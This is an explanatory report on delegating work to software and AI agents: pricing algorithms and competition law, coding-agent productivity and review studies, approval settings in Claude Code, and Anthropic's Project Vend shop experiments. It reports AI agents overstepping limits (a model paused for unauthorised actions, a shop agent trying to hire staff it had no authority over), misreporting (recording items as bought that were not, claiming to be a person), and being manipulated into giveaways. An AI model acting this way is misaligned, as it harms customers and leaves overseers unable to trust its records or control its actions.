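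Some work suggests that competition can survive. Better forecasts might make undercutting more tempting, because a program that predicts a busy weekend can time its price cut to win the most customers. Clark and Ershov note that, in theory, competition can strengthen or weaken depending on which combination of programs rivals adopt. In the German draft, stations with no local rival lowered their highest prices by about 1.2 cents after adopting a program, so some motorists may have gained.

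These points need not conflict with the increase in Germany, because the effect may depend on how the software works. Station owners seem to change little in the software. One supplier quoted in the draft reported that 80 to 90 per cent of them leave its program's default operation alone. Researchers have also tested few combinations of programs, since most research on algorithmic collusion, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, covers markets in which every firm runs the same algorithm. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that delegation by several competitors can raise prices, but not that it always will.

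### What a trial at one firm would miss

Suppose a chain installs pricing software at 50 stations whose neighbours set their prices by hand, and compares them with 50 similar stations without it. Going by the German estimates, it would probably find no clear change in margins. The chain might cancel the contract, and a regulator who saw the results might conclude the software was harmless. Both could be wrong about what would happen once the neighbours adopted it too.

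A larger trial of the same kind would only measure more precisely what happens when one station in each place adopts the software. To measure the effect of competitors adopting together, somebody would have to give the software to every station in some towns and to none in others, then follow them for well over a year. Competing chains could hardly organise this, because an agreement about who uses which pricing software, and where, might break competition law. A regulator or a software supplier would be better placed to do it. Otherwise researchers have to wait until firms happen to adopt at different times, as they did in Germany, and accept the added uncertainty.

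### What competition law forbids

Competition law is mainly concerned with how firms reach high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices, a looser form of coordination. Firms that agree to fix prices therefore break the law even if they use software to do it. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if its program and a rival's learned to keep prices high. Authorities usually look for communication between competitors, and Adler and Brandt have not communicated. Later statutes or rulings may have changed the law in some places.

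The case is different if competitors send private data to the same supplier. Suppose Adler and Brandt each send their hourly sales to one company, whose program uses both sets of figures to recommend a price to each. Adler's confidential information then affects Brandt's price, even if the two owners have never spoken. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. By 2023, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits of this kind against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, and another had accused Las Vegas hotel operators of coordinating prices through shared software.

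The German study does not show which of these situations it measured, because nobody knows whether the two stations in a pair used the same supplier or what data they shared. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software. This seems a cheap first step, and it would help authorities choose a remedy, since the two situations call for different ones. A ban on pooling private data would stop the hub but would not affect two programs that learn separately from public prices.

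For programs that learn separately, Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could prohibit particular pricing rules or test programs in simulated markets before firms use them. A prohibition is hard to apply to a learned model, because its code may contain no explicit rule to follow every price cut. Testing its behaviour is more promising, but a regulator could not condemn a program just for following rivals' cuts, since stations in ordinary competition do that too. The instructions given to language models are no easier to regulate, because an innocent-looking sentence changed prices substantially in the experiments.

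Firms may still have to explain an outcome that nobody ordered. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official in criminal antitrust enforcement, who warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. The speech gives firms a good reason to keep records of what their software does and why they chose it, though it does not make independent learning illegal.

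Governments can also change the rules of the market instead of judging the software. On 11 March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the German economics ministry proposed limiting how often petrol stations may raise their prices. Siemroth (2026) predicts that this would lower morning prices but raise evening prices, benefiting morning commuters and the firms but harming the motorists who care most about price. For Adler and Brandt, such a limit could make undercutting less attractive, because a station that had cut its price would have to wait longer before raising it again.

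## Coding agents: delegation that changes from month to month

A coding agent may make dozens of different decisions in an afternoon, whereas pricing software makes one kind of decision repeatedly. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit a program's files, run the program and use the results to choose its next action. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the proportion of projects with agent activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

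The division of work has changed just as quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot brought to many developers in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents, which appeared in early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Asynchronous agents, which followed within months, work through a whole task unattended and return a finished proposal. Some products now work in either mode, so two colleagues using the same tool may have given it different powers.

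### One change, from request to release

Suppose a bank's online loan calculator gives a borrower a repayment date of 31 April, and she complains. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug, and the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits to the project's main code.

| Step | What the agent may do | What a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask about anything unclear | Specify the fault and what would count as a correct result |
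| Editing | Find the date code, change it and run the tests | Approve or refuse each action, or interrupt |
| Pull request | Describe the finished change and submit it | Review the change and ask for corrections |
| Merging | Make the corrections | Decide whether the change joins the main code |
| Release | Usually nothing | Decide when customers get the new version |

A developer using a synchronous agent can intervene at every step. With an asynchronous agent, she may write the request and see nothing more until the pull request arrives, so her influence depends on how well she specifies the task and how carefully somebody reviews the result.

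"Fix the April date" is a poor specification because it doesn't say whether the payment falls on 30 April or 1 May. The answer is in the bank's loan contracts, which the agent may never see. The agent could wrongly choose 1 May, write tidy code and pass every test. A reviewer who checks only that the code works would approve it, and the calculator would give a different payment date from the contract.

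### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools save skilled people time. The study came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their own tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

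The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so it may have been slight. The gap between what the developers believed and the measured result is harder to dismiss. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times they took (about 0.6), so they could generally judge which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how the tool would affect those times.

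The slowdown was partly a failure to delegate well. The developers could leave the AI off, so someone who knew where it wasted time should have been about as fast with the option to use it as without. Some said they used it more than usual because of the experiment, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use. In the photograph experiments, people also handed over images without knowing which ones the machine would get right.

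Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's low reliability, and its lack of access to knowledge the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

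The researchers warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models. The result comes from 16 people who knew their projects extremely well and used tools that are now old.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed the result. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

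METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and an agent would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest. It would save her four of the 20 hours, or 20 per cent. If she keeps those four tasks out of an experiment, the experiment will show no saving.

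The experiment also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the tasks and developers.

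Other methods also have problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated working time from the messages that seven METR staff had typed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But agents can now start other agents and send them messages that may look just like a person's.

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and produce much larger estimates of the gains from AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, about their gains from AI early that year. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project.

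Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The median respondent also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of developers.

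The slowdown therefore can't be assumed to hold for current tools, and METR itself believes that developers now save time. The warning about self-reports still seems sound, although the second experiment did not produce a new measurement of the gap between developers' perceived and actual speed. The evidence that results depend on the setting is stronger, because a later study of one company found large gains in its newer code and little gain in its older code.

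### Writing code faster than people can review it

Saving time on writing code may do little to increase how much a team releases. Suppose a team can write 20 changes a week and its reviewers can read 24. With an agent, the team writes 40. It can now release 24 reviewed changes a week, 20 per cent more than before, while the other 16 join the review queue. A better agent that raised writing to 80 would add no more reviewed changes, and the queue would grow by 56 a week. Cutting the time per review by a quarter would let the team release 32 a week.

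The value of writing code faster therefore depends on how much code the team can review, an interaction like the one between the two steps of the loan decision. A team in this position can move people from writing to reviewing, make reviewing easier, or accept some changes without a person reading them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

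A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept growing with use, reaching twice its earlier level after about nine months. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so more productive developers may have used them more. When He and colleagues compared developers within the same month, to remove the effect of company-wide changes, the estimated gain at April 2026 usage levels fell to 1.46 times. They trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and treat the result as an upper bound for the industry because the firm did not limit spending. Its Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

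People do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. The increase was 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

Human review did not keep up as the firm's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

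People did more detailed reviewing in April 2026 than in early 2025, even though it covered a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the reported rates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Whether this did any harm is unclear. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change joined the main code, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. Both measures miss faults that nobody notices soon, such as the wrong date in the bank's calculator, which might go unnoticed until the following April. A silent approval may add nothing except a signature, though, and a human check can even reduce accuracy. The company may have lost little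 by dropping some reviews, but it could not tell which ones from its count of pull requests.

Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,100 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use.

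*On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true for pull requests written without AI. To protect a project, maintainers would normally check the work of the contributors they know least most closely, though these contributors may have been sending simpler changes.

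### From lines of code to software that people use

A pull request must still go through further steps before the code is released. Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these steps, comparing each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools.

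| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related edits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So the doubling at the company He and colleagues studied is consistent with the modest rise in releases here, because it occurred at an earlier step, where Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase.

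They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the previous step's output rises by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, output at the next step rises by a factor of

[θAᵖ + 1 − θ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next step's output responds to the input it receives from the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of human effort. The results fit a σ of 0.25 (p = −3), which means that more input makes up for very little of the missing effort.

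If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next step's output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. Even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people would have no more time to deal with the code. The gain shrinks again at each later step, so a modest improvement in reviewing or releasing code can help more than a large one in writing it.

The calculation holds human effort fixed, but a company can move people or automate the next step too, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with reviewing. The number of releases is also a rough measure, since one release can contain three improvements or thirty. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at whether people used more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either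 many of the extra apps are poor or customers need longer to find the good ones, and the data are not enough to tell which.

### Granting autonomy and taking it back

Developers also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic has published its own figures on this for Claude Code, a product it sells, but outsiders cannot check them against the underlying records.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per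 cent for new users.

Experienced users approve more of the agent's actions in advance but also interrupt it more often, which may simply mean that they check its work at a different point. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and so rarely needs to interrupt. With advance approval, the user has to watch and step in. More interruptions therefore do not prove closer supervision overall. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* attributes the shift to growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds the possibility that users took time to change the default settings, which required approval of each action. Those who disliked the agent may also have given up before they became experienced.

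Anthropic has since changed that default, and users on several of its plans now start without step-by-step approval (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Users had been approving 97 per cent of the agent's requests. The company takes this as a sign that approving can become a habit, but accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. A high approval rate does not show whether users approved out of habit or because the requests were safe, just as a low override rate could not show whether loan officers had stopped checking.

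Anthropic reports that its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also reports that business customers who use the mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, but those customers chose the mode, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more releases. The change of default matters whatever the figures show, because new developers who never open the settings used to approve each action and now do not, without having made a decision either way.

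Companies can also withdraw a model's autonomy for all their staff at once. In 2026 OpenAI paused its internal use of a long-running model after the model took unauthorised actions, and later restored limited access with added monitoring. A pause like this gives the company time to change what the model may do and who watches it, whereas an interruption by one user stops one piece of work.

### Actions that people want to approve first

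Interrupting an agent works well when a developer can undo what it has just done, but is much less useful after it has sent an email. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks included finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor and checking an assignment before submission.

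Students trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve its actions was strongest there, at 4.65. They were often unhappy when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret over an action the user would not have authorised, whether or not it contained a mistake.

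They suggest that trust falls most when an action is both irreversible and visible to other people, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. One email task is weak evidence for such a general claim. The high-stakes comparison was the assignment check, in which the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials, so the student could still check its answer before submitting anything. An agent that submitted the assignment itself might have caused just as much regret as the email.

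Larger surveys also found that many people want to hand over part of a task. *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) asked 272 people about 23 everyday situations, and partial delegation was the most common choice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional tasks. In their written answers, they often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final decision.

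The students were reacting to a real agent that sent an email in their name, while survey respondents imagine an agent that writes what they would have written. This difference may explain why the respondents were more willing to delegate communication. People may also be happy for an agent to draft a message but not to send it.

People want to keep doing some tasks themselves for reasons that better software would not remove. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation of it. But concern about privacy had no separate association with how much people wanted to automate once the analysis accounted for other factors. The survey measured stated preferences, which habits can change. Several of METR's developers, for example, had probably once enjoyed the tasks they now refused to do by hand.

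Developers may find it easier to give up control because their tools already provide what the students missed. A pull request shows the whole change before it reaches a customer, and version control keeps a history of every edit, so the team can restore the old code. An agent that sends emails has neither protection by default. Its designers can add a preview, but nobody can take back a sent message.

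## How organisations learn by trying: coal mines, an insurer and a shop run by a model

A software team can restore old code in minutes, but an organisation that breaks up experienced working groups may struggle to put them back together. British coal mines faced this problem when they adopted mechanised longwall mining. Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a summary of the 1951 study by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, describes how the new method split up small groups of miners who had organised their own work. Both safety and productivity had depended on these groups.

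A longwall is a long coal face that miners work in a repeating cycle. In the mines Trist studied later, one shift undercut the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it on to a conveyor, and a third moved the equipment forward. Mines commonly gave each task to a separate group, but the machinery did not require this. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall units that used the same cutting technology in the same seam, at neighbouring pits. On the conventional unit, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. On the "composite" unit, 41 men had formed a single group that shared its pay equally and rotated tasks and shifts under its own system.

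| Result | Conventional unit | Composite unit |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent on extra tasks outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the shovelling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks of work before the unit lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output, as a share of the unit's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The conventional groups created extra work for each other. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some for the next shift to dig out. Only 7 of the 32 percentage points of extra work were unavoidable, and nobody objected to the rest because the mine paid for it.

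The composite unit produced 51 per cent more coal per man, but it had a thicker layer of coal and more reliable haulage. The last row adjusts for both, which reduces the unit's lead to about 22 per cent. Trist and colleagues say that comparing one pair of units can establish the direction of the effect, but not its size. The comparison also cannot show which part of the arrangement mattered, because pay, rotation and responsibility all differed, and the composite team had selected its own members.

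The second comparison was between two composite units at the same pit with the same pay agreement, but the men on one unit moved more freely between tasks. That unit extracted two to three percentage points more of the available coal. When conditions got harder, its one-day absences barely changed, while those on the other unit doubled. Rotation therefore probably helped, though shared pay and responsibility may explain more of the large gap in the first comparison.

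The miners had worked out the composite arrangement themselves. If every pit had used 14 groups, researchers who only observed would have had nothing to compare. This is a good reason to revive the action research that informed early studies of automation, as Lyytinen and colleagues want to do. In action research, investigators and an organisation change a practice together and study the effects in repeated rounds. Lyytinen and colleagues want information systems researchers to test, in many settings, new ways for people and machines to learn together, so that the resulting designs work in more than one place. They expect many scholars to find experimentation on this scale uncomfortable.

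### Problems that appear only in use

Designers often have the information they need to prevent a failure but don't see that it matters, as von Hippel and Tyre found in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (1995). They studied two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Within two years, 27 problems came up that were serious enough to repair and that engineers traced to a cause. Users or developers had known about five of them in advance, and the other 22 were surprises.

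In five of the 22 cases, the factory had the relevant information but the designers did not. For example, the placing machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board, and it sometimes failed on light yellow boards. The factory had sent the designers only green samples, and nobody thought to discuss colour. In ten more cases, the designers had the information but did not use it. They knew that the factory used solder paste, for instance, but tested with adhesive tape to avoid the rules on hazardous materials, so they never saw components slide off the mounds of paste.

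The last seven problems came from changes made after installation. In one case, engineers thinned the plastic film on the boards for an unrelated reason, and the inspection machine's laser began to reflect off metal inside them.

Von Hippel and Tyre call this way of discovering problems "interference finding". A machine running in its real surroundings produces an obvious symptom, and people trace it back to a mismatch that nobody had suspected. Designers could hardly have listed every mismatch beforehand, because a board has many properties and its colour became relevant only when an engineer chose a particular camera. More realistic tests might have caught some of the 15 older problems, at a cost, but not the seven that arose later. People found most of the older ones within a month, so a bank that installs new lending software should watch it most closely at first but keep watching it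 afterwards.

The sample is small, with only two machines at one company, and includes only problems that people noticed and explained. Learning machines may be harder to study this way because their failures often have no obvious symptom. For example, a lending model's unfounded scores look like any others.

Where people look also matters. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) found that different settings contain different clues about a problem. The developers learned about the yellow boards only after they went to the factory.

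Some technology also needs its users to finish it. In 1994 James Fleck described systems that each organisation assembles from components to suit its own requirements, and called the process "learning by trying". (He called the systems configurations, a different sense of the word from the one used so far.) Fleck argues, in a passage quoted in SysCoI's *learning by trying* (2017), that such systems "demand substantial user input and effort" if they are to succeed, and that this input can lead to significant innovation. SysCoI is optimistic that people can work out the problems of configuring social computing tools with time. Von Hippel and Tyre, however, conclude that "one can never get it right", because users keep changing what they do. Their view seems the better fit for a model that its vendor updates several times a year.

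### One round at an insurer

Action research deliberately exposes such problems and responds to them while the study is still running. A round usually consists of a diagnosis, a planned change, a period of use, an evaluation and a decision about what to change next. In *Toward Assimilated Use of Agentic Information Systems*, Cai, Tim and colleagues (2025) report on the first round at an Australian mutual insurer, where they helped 55 senior leaders use a generative AI tool.

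Their diagnosis has three parts. People use such tools differently, so their results are inconsistent. Much of the use is hard to see and depends on what colleagues think of it. People's efforts are also scattered and may not serve the organisation's priorities. These problems can make each other worse. An executive who fears the stigma of using AI won't show her colleagues the instruction that worked, so they go on getting poorer results.

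For the planned change, the researchers designed a "knowledge scaffolding artefact", presumably an aid that helps people build the knowledge they need. They wanted "assimilated use", meaning effective use by individuals and groups that together advances the organisation's goals.

As an invented example of how the rest of a round might go, suppose the aid is a shared page where leaders record what they asked the tool to do and what they had to correct. After six weeks, the page has 40 entries from 12 people, all describing successes. In interviews, several others admit they use the tool daily but are embarrassed by how much they correct. From usage figures alone, the company might have concluded that 43 of its 55 leaders had no interest in AI. The page has made good instructions easier to find, but the stigma remains. For the second round, the chief executive could post her own failures first,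 and the researchers would check whether other people's entries changed.

The Australian study is still in progress, so it provides more evidence on the obstacles leaders face than on whether the aid removes them. Senior leaders also have more freedom to try things than a claims handler with a daily quota, so the company would probably need a new diagnosis before extending the tool to other staff.

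### A shop run by a model

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, went through several similar rounds with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to reply to customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

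The agent found suppliers and refused orders for harmful items, but it ran the shop badly. It did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. One employee questioned a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Around 1 April, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, and Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

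Some of the users' input was useful, as Fleck would have expected. One customer suggested that the agent take advance orders for unusual items, and it began to offer this service.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what the companies changed in the second phase.

| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 | Better decisions | Hard to separate from the other changes |
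| The cost of each item always on view | Fewer sales at a loss | Also hard to separate |
| Required checks of price and delivery time before a quote | Realistic offers | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A "CEO" agent that approves financial decisions | Fewer giveaways | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | A clear division of roles | Many of its products made a profit |

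The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. It thinks the business may have made money despite the CEO agent, which granted requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. A second check adds little if the checker tends to miss the same errors, and the CEO agent had many of the same weaknesses as the agent it was checking because both ran on the same underlying model.

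The improvement is real, but nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the companies kept altering the setup and, according to Anthropic, its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. A shop with new customers every week would not have had that advantage.

People still made some of the decisions. The agent could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop agent also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Ordinary customers would be less likely to know the law on onion contracts or to mention it.

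Tests outside the company were harder. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated an agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In a later test, described in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), about 25 Fortune journalists sent an agent requests. It rejected a forged letter asking for banned goods, but lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not.

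In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent, Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Its early mistakes included faulty staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written. This failure to apply its own policy resembles the return of the discount codes a year earlier, despite newer models and better tools. A visitor in September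 found no customers and a business losing money fast. That was one visit, but the shop has clearly been harder to run than a vending machine.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubts humans could do much better with the vending machine, though the article gives no figures to support this. He accepts that simpler businesses suit the agents better.

### Four ways to try an arrangement

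Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business beside the real one. A bank could do this by having software score every application without showing the scores to its officers. This harms nobody, and the bank learns how the software handles this year's applicants, including any equivalent of the yellow boards. But the bank doesn't learn how officers or applicants would respond to the software. If Project Vend's agent had worked unseen, nobody could have talked it into a discount. The bank also can't check whether the software was right to approve people its officers refused.

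In a staged release, the bank gives the software a few powers and adds more if things go well. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, describes three tiers, using billing enquiries as an example. In the first, software drafts a reply and a person sends it. In the second, software sends standard replies itself if the records match and nothing unusual comes up. In the third, it closes a defined class of routine cases without prior approval. He insists that each move up needs its own evidence, because success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next.

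A staged release limits the damage and shows how people respond. It is much less reliable for showing what caused a change, since a fall in errors may come from an easier month or a better group of applicants. Small stages can also miss arrangements that work only when several steps change together, and effects that depend on scale, such as borrowers learning to tailor their applications to the model.

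A randomised field trial, such as the MASAI trial of breast screening, is the best way to establish what caused a result, because its groups should differ only by chance. It can estimate how much an arrangement helps, but it may not show why. It also works best if the arrangement stays fixed, which prevents people from repairing faults as they find them. If officers pick up habits from the software and apply them to files in the comparison group, the trial will understate or overstate the effect.

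Action research lets investigators fix problems during the study and can uncover things that nobody had planned to measure, such as embarrassment about corrections. Investigators can also change several steps at once, which helps when the steps interact. But action research gives poor estimates of the size of effects, and investigators have a reason to see improvement because they have usually helped to design what they are judging. What works at one insurer may also depend on its chief executive.

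A sensible bank would use more than one method. It could run the software unseen for a few weeks, work through the surprises with a small group of officers, and run the randomised trial only once the arrangement has stopped changing every week.

### What a small improvement costs to detect

Waiting for the arrangement to settle makes sense because trials need so many cases. Suppose the bank hopes that a new arrangement will cut its error rate from 5 to 4 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80 per cent power), and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of cases needed in each group is about

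n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With 0.05 and 0.04, this gives 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 cases per group. A fall from 5 to 3 per cent would need only about 1,500, while a fall from 5 to 4.5 per cent would need about 28,000.

If the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, it needs more than 13 months to reach 13,400. If it counts a default within a year as an error, it then has to wait another 12 months for the last results. Project Vend went through three models in less than a year, so the bank might finish with a precise estimate for software it had already replaced.

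The calculation also assumes that the bank assigns each file at random. To stop habits carrying over, it might instead assign each officer to one group. Files handled by the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. If every officer handles 200 files and the correlation between results for the same officer is only 0.01, the bank needs about three times as many files (1 + 199 × 0.01), or roughly 20,000 files and 100 officers in each group.

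The bank could keep the trial running across updates and record which version handled each file. The trial would then test a way of working with whatever model is current, which may be more useful. But the bank could not assume that the benefit was the same for every version.

### Who bears the errors

The most serious objection to learning in the field is that an organisation's mistakes harm other people. Project Vend's customers were employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agent, and most of the losses fell on the shop. By August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000, so little money was at stake. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses, however, has not agreed to take part in a trial and may never learn that she was in one.

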